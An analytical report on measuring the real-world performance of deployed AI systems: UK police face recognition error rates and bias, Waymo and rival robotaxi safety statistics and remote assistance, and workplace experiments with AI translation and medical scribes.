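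Eight of the 10 people falsely flagged were Black. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on the ethnic make-up of the crowds that passed the cameras, which the alert figures don't include. If half of those people were Black, chance alone would produce eight or more Black people out of 10 about 5% of the time. If a third were, it would do so about 0.3% of the time. The small sample is a reason to collect more data, but it does not show that the system treats everyone alike.

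The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports more than 170 arrests in six months with fixed cameras in Croydon. It also reports a 10.5% fall in crime in the area compared with the same period a year earlier, which the Met credits to the cameras. The arrests resulted directly from the deployment, but the fall in crime may not have, because a comparison with the previous year does not show what would have happened without the cameras.

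### Misses

The Met's log, like most police records, does not record how many watchlisted people the software missed. If the software recognised 89% of those who passed the cameras, as it did in the NPL's test, the 2,067 correct alerts in the year to September 2025 would imply about 255 misses. If it recognised only half, it would have missed 2,067. The published numbers of faces, alerts and arrests would be the same in both cases.

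Face recognition may work less well in the street than in tests. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, cites a finding that error rates of live systems rise by up to 9.3% outside a testing environment, and mentions crowds, poor images and partly hidden faces as causes.

Part of the improvement since 2019 may have come from a stricter threshold, which reduces false alerts but makes the system miss more people on the watchlist, and the log doesn't record those misses. A force can therefore improve its public record by setting the threshold high. The Met could measure how often the system misses people by adding photographs of a few dozen volunteers to each watchlist and having the volunteers walk past the van at busy times, ideally without looking at the camera.

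### Searches after a crime

Police search pictures from crimes far more often than the Met's live face recognition produces alerts. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, cites the police inspectorate's figure of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. In Scotland, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found 81 positive matches from 4,006 searches in 2023–24, or 2%.

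Neither percentage measures accuracy. Software with a low threshold will return a candidate for almost any picture, so the 74% may include many searches in which every candidate was the wrong person. The Scottish figure appears to count only searches that gave police a lead. Poor photographs may also have lowered it. A sizeable portion of the custody pictures taken in Scotland from 2019 to 2024 could not be used for matching, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*. Computer Weekly reports that the Scottish review had no false positive or false negative rates and therefore concluded that nobody could assess how reliable or fair the system was.

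Investigators' wish for more leads can conflict with accuracy. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police forces successfully lobbied to keep using a system they knew to be biased after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. Investigators notice at once when they lose leads, but people wrongly included in the results usually never find out.

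The Home Office asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary to examine these searches after the NPL found that the software wrongly returned Black and Asian people far more often than white people. The inspectors' report, published in November 2026, covers only searches made after a crime. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of The Guardian's account, some investigators did not know that a search result is "intelligence rather than evidence" and that they needed to make further enquiries before acting on it. Some made too few enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on a result that they took inappropriate action.

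The inspectors also found that users had uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. These mistakes happen before the software compares anything, and a high accuracy figure from tests on good mugshots may make officers trust the results too much.

This is harder to investigate because police do not always log their searches, according to CaraComp's account of the inspection, so someone could become a suspect without any record of why. Live deployments are better documented, though they have attracted more protest. The UK's data protection regulator found better compliance in live use than in searches after a crime, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

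### Wrongful arrests

A face recognition search after a crime can return similar faces even when the culprit is not in the database. An innocent person's face in the results is therefore an expected error, which officers have to catch. If they arrest that person without other evidence, they are mainly responsible for the mistake.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a check on a face recognition match failed to catch the error. Software had matched a poor picture of a watch thief to an old driving-licence photograph of Williams. Police then showed a set of photographs to a security consultant, who had seen the thief only on video and picked Williams. This added very little independent evidence, because the software had chosen Williams for his resemblance to the man in the video, and a person comparing his photograph with the same video was likely to see the resemblance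 too. Evidence of where Williams had been that day would have been a better test.

POST reports that face recognition was implicated in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in Britain in January 2026. In such cases, software errors and police errors are hard to separate. An officer who fails to check the software's results puts everyone in them at risk, but if Black and Asian people appear in them more often, they face more of that risk. Better software would put fewer innocent people in the results, and better checks by police would protect those who still appear.

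Nobody can calculate an error rate from wrongful arrests at present, either. The number of searches is known, but the arrests to which a wrong match contributed can't be counted if officers didn't record the search. The cases that reach the press are probably those where the suspect had a strong alibi or a good lawyer. Some critics, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation's Guariglia (2025) in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, consider the technology too dangerous even if it is fully accurate.

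### Borders and airport gates

Some border records resemble police logs. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, a UK government dataset, covers cameras at the Welsh port of Holyhead. Over three days and ten ferry sailings, one camera scanned 2,038 faces against a watchlist of 1,942 people and produced no alerts. This is almost no evidence about accuracy, because one would expect only one or two alerts from so few faces even at the rate of the Met, which uses a much longer watchlist.

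Automatic passport gates are easier for the software because it only has to compare a cooperative traveller with one passport photograph, but equipment and staffing can still cause failures. In 2018, the US Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that a face recognition pilot for departing passengers had confirmed the identity of only 85% of those it processed. The inspector general blamed poor network connections, too few dedicated staff and rushed boarding, none of which a laboratory test of the matching software would have revealed.

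The errors visible at a border gate are the opposite of those visible in the street. A gate that fails to recognise a genuine traveller sends them to an officer, who can record the mistake. But if it accepts an impostor, the person walks through and the gate logs a successful crossing. The number of rejected travellers is therefore a much better measure of inconvenience than of security.

Base rates matter at passport gates too. Suppose one traveller in 100,000 uses someone else's passport, and the gates stop all the impostors but also reject 2% of genuine travellers. Out of a million people, officers would see about 20,000 genuine travellers and 10 impostors. An officer who has just cleared hundreds of wrongly rejected travellers may be inclined to clear the next person too. Impostors are also likely to choose the passport of someone who looks like them, so a false match rate measured on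 random pairs of strangers would understate the risk.

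## Road records of driverless cars

Failures in use are better documented for driverless cars than for face recognition. When a driverless car hits something, somebody usually complains or has to pay for the damage, whereas a passport gate can admit an impostor without leaving any trace. US regulators also require companies to report crashes. These records are needed more for driving, because outsiders can learn very little from driving benchmarks about which cars are fit to carry passengers.

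### What driving benchmarks measure

For years the standard test was KITTI, which Andreas Geiger, Philip Lenz and Raquel Urtasun published in 2012. They drove a car with cameras and a laser scanner around Karlsruhe, Germany, and labelled the recordings. The best-known task tests perception, which is only part of driving. Software has to find the cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and it gets credit for a car if the box it draws overlaps the true one by at least 70%.

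A later benchmark, nuScenes, has 1,000 clips of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, some of them in rain or at night. Researchers came to use it to test planning as well as perception. In the planning test, the software plots a path for the next three seconds, and the closer that path is to the human driver's, the better the score. Half a metre of error is harmless in an empty lane but could kill a cyclist. In 2023 Jiang-Tian Zhai and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese internet company, showed that a small network that used only data on how the car had been moving, and no camera images, scored about as well as leading systems. Zhiqi Li and colleagues later explained that this was possible because the car goes straight on in about three quarters of the clips.

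These tests are "open-loop", meaning that the software's decisions have no effect on what happens next. In a closed-loop simulator, the car goes where the software steers it, so a small mistake can grow into a crash. CARLA, a widely used simulator, has a public leaderboard that multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. A car that finishes the route but hits a pedestrian scores 50 out of 100, the same as a car that drives faultlessly for half the route and then stops.

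The two kinds of test can also rank software differently. Daniel Dauner and colleagues found in 2023 that planners that imitated human paths well often drove badly in closed-loop simulation, where a simple set of hand-written rules did better. How well a closed-loop score predicts real driving depends on whether the simulated pedestrians behave like real ones. Robotaxi companies run large simulations of their own, but they don't normally enter public competitions with the software they use to carry passengers, so there are no public results comparing Waymo and Baidu on a shared test.

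### California's disengagement reports

Without such a test, journalists and investors ranked companies by miles driven per disengagement. A disengagement is when the software fails or the driver takes over for safety, and California required every company testing cars with a safety driver to report them. The ratio seemed to show how far each car could drive by itself.

In 2019 Baidu came first with 18,050 miles per disengagement, ahead of Waymo with 13,219. But Baidu had driven only about 108,000 miles in the state, with six disengagements, while Waymo had driven 1.45 million miles with 110. With so few disengagements, the 95% confidence interval for Baidu's figure runs from about 8,000 to 49,000 miles. Baidu's figure for the previous year was 206 miles, and an 88-fold improvement in one year is hard to believe unless the company also changed where it drove or what it counted.

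Companies chose their own routes and decided which takeovers had been necessary for safety. A cautious company that told its drivers to take over early might report more disengagements than a reckless one. Waymo's average distance between disengagements fell from about 30,000 miles in 2020 to 8,000 in 2021, the year it began carrying members of the public in San Francisco, a harder city to drive in. If this figure measured progress, the drop would mean that Waymo's software got almost four times worse. The disengagement reports also left out commercial rides with no safety driver.

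### The fleets in late 2026

According to Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week across six metropolitan areas in February 2026, and it operated in 15 US cities by late October. Fraga (2026), in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*, reported in October that Waymo's cars had traveled more than 300 million miles without a driver.

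Waymo's national ride total for the autumn is harder to establish. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, started from 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco Bay Area and scaled up by fleet size to get 4 million. That is almost certainly too high. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, shows that Waymo reported 1.53 million rides to California's regulator for September, its busiest month ever, and that this figure included Los Angeles. Herger's list of fleets, taken from Bloomberg, is more useful. It adds up to about 3,800 cars, more than 2,100 of them in San Francisco and Los Angeles. If all of Waymo's cars were as busy as the Californian ones, the company would give about 640,000 rides a week. Many of the others are in newly opened cities, so the true number is probably lower, and well short of Waymo's target of one million.

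The number of cities served is even less informative, because it depends on how cities are grouped and service areas vary widely in size. At the start of September, Waymo served 13 metropolitan areas, or 14 cities, or 15 cities if San José is counted separately from San Francisco. Its service area around San Francisco was over 330 square miles, while Waymo lists its Las Vegas area as 24 square miles.

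According to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a report on Baidu's results, the company's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter of 2026 and had passed 390 million (about 240 million miles) in total by the end of October. Apollo Go's "footprint" of 30 cities includes London and Hong Kong, where it was still testing. The total also combines kilometres driven under different levels of supervision. A year earlier, Baidu had counted 240 million autonomous kilometres, of which 140 million were fully driverless.

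Tesla is much further behind in driverless distance. Its Robotaxi service began in Austin in 2025 with Tesla employees in the cars to monitor them. In August 2026 the Austin fleet seemed to be running without these monitors (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). Tesla's total without a monitor rose from 380,000 miles in late July to over a million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*) and nearly two million by the end of that month (苏, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*). Waymo drives that far in California in less than a week. Tesla also had 1.74 million subscribers to its "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" software, but they have to watch the road, so their miles are not evidence of driverless operation.

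A company can restore human supervision after removing it. Aurora, an American developer of driverless lorries, first ran them between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel in the spring of 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the lorry's manufacturer. This change would not have appeared in a count of Aurora's autonomous miles.

### When miles rise and rides fall

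One deployment indicator can improve while another worsens for the same fleet. The table shows Waymo's results in California, based on Hubbard's figures. Some second-quarter values are calculated from the percentage changes Hubbard gives.

| Waymo in California, 2026 | April–June | July–September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 28.2 million | 33.3 million | +18% |
| Rides | 4.2 million | 4.1 million | −3% |
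| Miles with a rider aboard | 16.6 million | 17.3 million | about +5% |
| Share of miles with no rider | 41.1% | 47.9% | +6.8 points |
| Collisions | 291 | 201 | −31% |
| Collisions per million miles | 10.3 | 6.0 | −41% |

In this table, Waymo's total driving grew by 18% but its rides fell, so the figures could be used to argue either that Waymo grew or that its business shrank. Passenger miles rose despite the fall in rides because the average ride lengthened from 3.93 miles to 4.25. Total driving grew faster than passenger miles because miles driven without an assigned ride rose by half in a single quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been preparing new areas, or that Waymo may not yet have spread its cars efficiently after a pause in freeway service. The figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

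A mile driven without a passenger tests the driving software as well as a mile with one, since the car faces the same traffic, but it adds nothing to the amount of transport Waymo provides. Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California* reports the distance passengers travel, which stayed below half a million miles a month until mid-2024 and had reached nearly five million by September 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 it averaged about 5.8 million miles a month. Growth has clearly slowed, though July and August were weak months and rides in September were 50% above the year before.

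Other Bets, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo, took in $372 million in the quarter, only 8% more than a year earlier, and lost $2.05 billion. The division includes other businesses, so Hong's figures don't show how much Waymo loses on a ride, but they do suggest that investors are still paying for part of the service.

### How to compare a robotaxi with human drivers

A count of crashes alone is also misleading. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, but its fleet there grew so fast that the number of crashes per mile fell (Enrico, 2026, *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*). Of the 186 crashes there in 2026 up to 5 October, 82 happened while the Waymo was standing still, and over 80% caused no apparent injury.

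Those rates aren't directly comparable with police statistics for human drivers, because Waymo has to report even a scratch in a car park, which most people would not report to the police. Researchers therefore compare only crashes above some level of severity, such as those that caused any injury, set off an airbag, or caused a serious injury or death. They count every such crash involving a Waymo, whoever was at fault.

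They also have to match the places. If Waymo drives *m* miles in a city where human drivers have *r* injury crashes per mile, people would be expected to have *mr* injury crashes over the same distance. Adding up the cities gives

$$E = \sum_c m_c\, r_c$$

and the reduction is 1 − *A*/*E*, where *A* is the number of crashes Waymo actually had. Suppose people have four injury crashes per million miles in one city and two in another, and Waymo does three quarters of its driving in the first. The right benchmark is 3.5 per million, and a plain average of the two cities would have set it too low at 3. The same applies within a city, since robotaxis spend much of their time downtown, where crashes are more common. Waymo's researchers therefore also weight human crash rates by the parts of the city where the cars drive.

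The adjustment for underreporting is the most open to dispute. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Correcting for this raises the crash rate for human drivers, which makes Waymo look better by comparison.

### The safety results

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo used this method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), published in the peer-reviewed journal Traffic Injury Prevention. Over those 56.7 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than the human benchmark, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The largest reduction, 96%, was in injury crashes between vehicles at junctions.

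*Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), by Di Lillo and colleagues from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, uses insurance liability claims instead of police records. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had nine claims for property damage and two for injury. Human drivers in the same postcodes would have had about 78 and 26, so Waymo had 88% and 92% fewer. The newness of Waymo's cars could explain part of the difference, but the reductions were still 86% and 90% in a comparison with recent models driven by people. Liability claims come closer than crash counts to measuring fault, because they are usually made against the party thought to be responsible. But two injury claims are very few, and some claims take years to settle.

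Waymo's latest update, of 24 September 2026, covers 270 million miles up to the end of June in five metropolitan areas, now including Atlanta. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, a difference of 841 crashes, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. The first two figures imply that human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes over the same distance, while Waymo had about 185. Without any of the disputed correction for underreporting, the human total would fall to about 700, and Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes.

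The result has also held up as the service grew. The distance driven increased almost fivefold between the 56.7-million-mile study and the new update, while the reductions for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists stayed the same or improved slightly. Local tuning alone would not easily explain this.

Other companies' claims are much weaker. 凤凰网's *李彦宏APEC谈自动驾驶* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, as saying robotaxis are about ten times as safe as human drivers, but it gives no crash count or comparison group. Compton's *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (2026) reports Tesla's claim about its first 380,000 miles without monitors. Even if "notable" meant any injury, human drivers would average only 1.4 injury crashes over that distance at the rate implied by Waymo's update, and would have none about a quarter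 of the time.

### Objections to Waymo's figures

Waymo employees wrote most of the studies, and Waymo supplied the mileage. Peer reviewers can check the methods but cannot verify the mileage. However, the company would find it hard to hide serious crashes, because NHTSA requires it to report them and publishes the reports, and police, hospitals and lawyers keep their own records. The California figures go to a different regulator under different rules. They show collisions of all kinds falling to 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters published in that format.

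A stronger objection is that the human benchmark is the average driver. That average includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at their phones, so it may not matter to a passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober professional. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes as the average (a made-up figure), Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 64% instead of 82%. The average driver is still the right comparison for pedestrians, who don't get to choose which cars pass them.

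Waymo has also compared its software with a more demanding benchmark, a model of a driver who is sober and never looks away. In simulations of real fatal crashes in Arizona, the model driver avoided 62.5% and Waymo's software avoided 75%. This is encouraging, but the set of crashes was small and Waymo ran both simulations itself. Waymo made a similar comparison after one of its cars hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting the child, who had minor injuries. Waymo calculated that an attentive person would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour.

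Some of the advantage may come from easier driving, since Waymo decides where its cars go and can suspend service in a storm. Comparing Waymo with human drivers in the same cities and neighbourhoods accounts for location, but only partly for weather and time of day. The peer-reviewed study excluded freeways from both the Waymo and human data. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, but those crashes are more severe, so freeway driving needs its own human benchmark. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened to riders in September, too late to be included in the 270 million miles. According to Enrico, specialists also caution that the evidence is still limited and comes from controlled operating areas.

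A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who can get hurt, but in California in the summer of 2026, Waymo's cars drove nearly half their miles with nobody aboard and the rest without a driver. The same collision is therefore less likely to injure somebody in a Waymo, even if the driving is no better. This must account for some of the 82%, but it can't explain why Waymo had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, or why property damage claims fell nearly as much as injury claims.

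### How many miles would show that Waymo kills fewer people

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so they take far longer to measure. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND worked out how long in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used the US rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car had a death rate of *R* per mile, the probability of driving *M* miles without any death would be e^(−*RM*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *R*, that probability has to be no more than 5%, so

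$$M = \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{R} = \frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

Kalra and Paddock found this number discouraging because a fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night would have needed over 12 years to drive that far. The 270 million miles in Waymo's safety update fall just short of the threshold. Waymo had passed 300 million miles by October, which is enough if there were no deaths over that distance.

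At least two people died in 2025 in crashes that involved a Waymo. In January, a speeding car in San Francisco hit an empty Waymo and other vehicles waiting at a traffic light, killing someone in another car. In September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that was waiting for a pedestrian while making a turn. A second car then hit the motorcyclist and drove away. By the available accounts, the Waymo did not cause either crash.

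With two deaths, the 3.0 in the formula becomes 6.3, and the distance needed rises to about 578 million miles. Any further death would raise it again. Two deaths over 300 million miles is a rate of 0.67 per 100 million, lower than the human rate of 1.09, but the true rate could be as high as 2.1. Waymo therefore can't yet claim with 95% confidence that its cars are involved in fewer deaths per mile than human-driven cars.

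Excluding crashes that Waymo did not cause would bring the count back to zero, but the human benchmark would then have to exclude blameless drivers too, which would increase the required distance. A two-car collision that kills one person adds one death to the national total but appears in the records of both cars, which biases the comparison against Waymo. However, the national rate includes fast rural roads, where far more people die per mile than in the cities where Waymo operates, and this biases the comparison in Waymo's favor.

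The formula also assumes that the same software drove every mile, but Waymo has replaced its software many times. The early miles are evidence about today's cars only if each version was at least as safe as the one before.

None of this weakens the results on injuries. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and a fleet with no injuries could show a lower rate in under four million miles. Small improvements are harder to show. They calculated that a fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles to show that it has 20% fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo's safety can be measured this early because its injury rate is so much lower than that of human drivers.

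### What remote assistants do

A Waymo can send a question to a remote assistant if, for example, a removal van blocks the lane and a man waves at the car. The assistant sees the camera images and may answer that the lane is closed or suggest a path around the van. The car's software decides whether to follow the suggestion and controls the steering and braking. Nobody watches every car remotely, ready to brake, and the assistants can't prevent a crash that is half a second away.

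In California the assistants helped 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the second quarter. The number per 100 rides rose from about 3.3 to 4.0, because the count includes help given to empty cars. The rate per mile is the better measure of the software, and by that measure the cars did not become more independent over the summer, though they may have been driving in less familiar places.

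The total comes to about 73 requests an hour across the state. If each took three minutes, four people working without a break could answer them all. Driving the same 33 million miles at 15 miles per hour would have required about 1,000 people at the wheel at any given moment. In practice, more than four assistants are needed because requests arrive in clusters. Waymo told US senator Ed Markey in a February 2026 letter that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time, for some 3,000 cars. Driverless rides with no request for help clearly count as replacement under the definition used so far, and even the others need only moments of a person's time.

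Cruise, Waymo's former rival, needed remote help far more often. Its chief executive acknowledged in 2023 that its cars got remote assistance every four or five miles. Waymo's figure in California was about every 200 miles. The companies may have counted differently, because Waymo's figure covers stops at which the remote team helped a car, while Cruise's included cases in which the car asked for help and then solved the problem itself. Different definitions alone probably don't explain a fortyfold gap.

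Outsiders have much less evidence about Tesla. In the blog *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a determined critic of the company, points to five interventions by remote operators in the latest federal crash reports on its robotaxis. These cases don't show how often operators intervene on ordinary trips, but they are a reason to ask what "unsupervised" means before comparing Tesla's miles with anyone else's.

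A small remote staff also creates a risk that single-car statistics don't capture, because many cars can need help at once, whereas human drivers decide for themselves. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dead light as a four-way stop, and they crossed thousands of such junctions that day, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. So many requests arrived at once that the answers came late, and cars stood in the middle of junctions until Waymo suspended the service.

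### Where the cars can't go yet

Waymo began offering freeway trips to the public in late 2025 but had to halt them in May 2026. It began gradually resuming them at the end of July. Rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, 9% below June, then rose 24% in September. Hubbard links the dip to the pause, though other causes may have contributed. Losing one type of road can evidently make the whole service less useful, since a trip to an airport may take twice as long on side streets.

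Permission to drive somewhere is a poor measure of the operating domain. In its California filing, Waymo listed 6,298 census tracts (small statistical areas) in 18 counties, up from 1,796 in five. The increase followed the regulator's approval of a larger territory in August, not a tripling of the area where people could get a ride. The published filing leaves out the number of trips in each tract. The openings Waymo announces are smaller. In late October, it added nearly 250 square miles across five metropolitan areas. Weather also limits the domain, and Denver's riders have not yet had a winter with the service.

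Crash statistics did not show that Waymo's cars sometimes failed to stop for school buses. American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus puts out its stop sign and flashes its red lights, because children may be crossing. By late November 2025, the Austin school district had recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. NHTSA had already opened an investigation in October, after a similar case in Atlanta. Waymo issued a software recall covering more than 3,000 cars, but the district found further violations after the company had updated its software. The National Transportation Safety Board began its own investigation in January 2026.

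No child was hurt in the Austin cases, so they did not raise Waymo's injury rate. A human driver who passes a school bus may have had a moment of carelessness, but a flaw in Waymo's software can cause the same mistake in every car that runs it, at every bus stop in the city, until engineers find a fix that works.

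## Experiments with translation and speech tools at work

A driverless car's crash record measures the software's own driving, but a person usually stays in charge when using translation and speech tools at work. The useful measure of these tools is therefore how much more that person gets done. Benchmarks can't measure this, because a better draft saves little time if the translator still has to check every line. Usage counts can't measure it either, and even if translators who use AI finish sooner, they may have been faster to begin with.

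In a workplace experiment, researchers avoid this problem by choosing at random who gets the tool. If the experiment is large enough, the people with and without the tool are alike on average in skill and enthusiasm, so a later difference in their output must come from the tool. Sometimes a company happens to introduce a tool in some places and not others, and researchers can treat that as a "natural experiment".

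### Translators with weaker and stronger models

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) linked the size of AI models directly to paid work. Merali, an economist at Yale, recruited 300 translators with at least a year of professional experience from the freelancing sites Freelancer and Fiverr, 100 each for Spanish, Hindi and Arabic. Each translated one text from English without help, then five more that took about ten minutes each, including a parliamentary question about a bad harvest and a passage of fiction.

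For those five texts, translators were randomly assigned to work alone or with one of 13 language models. The models differed in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. Three vetted professionals marked each translation out of seven. The translators earned a flat $10, plus $2 for every translation that scored six or more.

Translators working alone took 601 seconds per text, while those using any of the models took 414, or 31% less. The average grade was also slightly higher with a model, at 4.71 instead of 4.51, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Model size had a clearer effect.

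| Outcome | Change for each tenfold increase in training compute |
|---|---|
| Time per text | 12.3% less |
| Grade | 0.25 points higher out of 7 |
| Earnings per minute | 16.1% higher |

The comparison between models is better supported than the comparison with no AI. It uses 1,392 translations, while the group without AI produced only 108, the work of about 22 people. Merali's standard errors imply that the true time saving from having a model could be from about 14% to 48%. The estimate that a tenfold increase in compute saves 12.3% also depends somewhat on method, and it fell to about 9% when Merali analysed time in proportional terms instead of seconds.

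Larger models are also usually newer and better designed, so some of the gains attributed to compute may come from other improvements. Merali (2025) tried to separate the two in a second experiment, reported in a paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks, and each year of model progress cut the time they needed by 8%. Merali attributes 56% of the gains to more compute and 44% to better algorithms. The gains were smaller when the work required the AI to use other software tools.

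Slower translators benefited more from larger models. Those who took longer than the median when translating unaided saved 21.1% of their time for each tenfold increase in compute, compared with 4.9% for the faster half, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Merali calls the two halves low-skilled and high-skilled, but the split was based only on speed, and some of the slow translators may have been careful rather than unskilled.

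Merali also used the results to revise Acemoglu's estimate of how much AI would raise productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) in ten years, from 0.7% to 6.9%. Merali raised the average saving on affected tasks from 27% to about 61%, which multiplies the result by 2.3, and the share of those tasks worth automating from 23% to 100%, which multiplies it by 4.3. The higher saving depends on the translators' trend continuing up to models trained with about 100,000 times as much compute as the largest ones tested, but the experiment covered only slightly more than a hundredfold range. Merali used 100% because AI assistance for all the translations together cost less than a dollar. That is persuasive for short texts, but it leaves out what a company spends on fitting AI into its other systems.

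The 31% figure probably overstates the saving for most working translators, because the comparison group had no software and many professionals already start from a machine-translated draft. Merali's participants rated their familiarity with AI translation tools at 4.15 out of 5.

### Time saved and errors left in post-editing

*QE4PE* (2025) tested highlighting the words likely to be wrong in drafts that translators post-edit. The highlights made translators working from English into Italian significantly faster but hardly affected those working into Dutch. On biomedical texts, two thirds of the translators who had used highlights were slower with them than without, some by as much as half. The round without highlights came last, so practice may explain part of this difference. Wrong highlights also slow translators down, because they stop to check words that were right.

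Errors left in a translation are harder to measure than editing time. *QE4PE* could log keystrokes automatically, but somebody has to read a translation to find what the post-editor missed. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) collected scientific abstracts corrected by two groups of post-editors, but marked the errors in only about twenty texts and left several hundred unmarked because the work was slow and tiring. In WMT's 2026 competition, raters scored post-edited translations below those that people had written from scratch, which suggests that post-editors left some weaknesses of the machine translation uncorrected.

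A study in the European Association for Machine Translation's *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference* (2026) tries to identify machine translations that need no post-editing. A panel of language models predicts whether a translation contains a major or critical error, and a company could publish those that pass. The panel matched or beat the best single model in nearly every condition across nine language pairs. Such a filter would replace translators on the texts that pass and leave them with the worst drafts. A study of post-editing speed might therefore show translators taking longer per text, even though their total hours could fall.

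### eBay's better translations

Shoppers in Latin America use eBay's American site, where software translates their searches into English and the titles of the listings into Spanish. Until 2014 eBay used Microsoft's Bing Translator for this. It switched to its own system for searches in May of that year and for titles in July. Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2018), in *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, used the switch as a natural experiment. They compared the growth of US exports on eBay to Spanish-speaking Latin America with the growth of exports to countries that did not get the new system:

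$$\text{effect} = (\ln Y_{\text{LA, after}} - \ln Y_{\text{LA, before}}) - (\ln Y_{\text{other, after}} - \ln Y_{\text{other, before}})$$

Here *Y* is the number of items exported. The subtraction removes anything that affects both groups of countries equally, such as Christmas shopping. The estimate would be wrong if exports to Latin America had been about to grow faster anyway, but exports to the two groups had moved in parallel for the previous year.

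eBay's translations looked modestly better than Bing's. At least two of three linguists accepted 91.4% of eBay's translations of the 500 most common searches, compared with 84.4% of Bing's. The working paper reported a 17.5% rise in exports. MIT News' *When machine learning packs an economic punch* gives 10.9%, the figure from the final version in *Management Science*. The lower figure is safer to use, and it is still a large effect for a gain of seven percentage points in accepted translations.

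The result is less surprising when we count failures. The share of translated searches that the linguists rejected fell from 15.6% to 8.6%, a drop of nearly half. A bad translation can lose the sale, because a shopper can't buy from a listing they never see, however good the rest of the site's Spanish is. For example, Bing translated "celulares" as "cellular", while eBay's system produced "cell phones".

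The gains were largest where translation mattered most. In the working paper, each additional word in a product's title added 1.3 percentage points to the effect on exports. Exports grew more for varied goods such as clothes and antiques than for phones and books, which have standard product numbers. They also grew more among inexperienced buyers. A general boom in Latin American shopping would not obviously produce this pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also considered whether eBay had advertised more in the region, but found no unusual rise in new buyers.

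The extra trade came from translation that nobody would have paid a person to do, not from replacing translators, since a machine had already been translating the searches.

### Trials of AI scribes

An AI scribe records a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the medical note, which the doctor then corrects. Some doctors have employed human scribes for the same purpose.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), published in NEJM AI, reports a trial of two commercial scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot and Nabla, at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Researchers randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to use one of the scribes or work as usual for two months from November 2024. Doctors with Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the comparison group. Those with DAX spent 1.7% less, which was not statistically significant. But the confidence intervals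 overlap widely (1.8% to 17.2% less time for Nabla, and 9.4% less to 5.9% more for DAX), so the trial doesn't establish that Nabla is the better product.

The savings were small partly because doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits and DAX in only 33.5%. If all of Nabla's saving came from the visits in which doctors used it, the notes for those visits took about a third less time.

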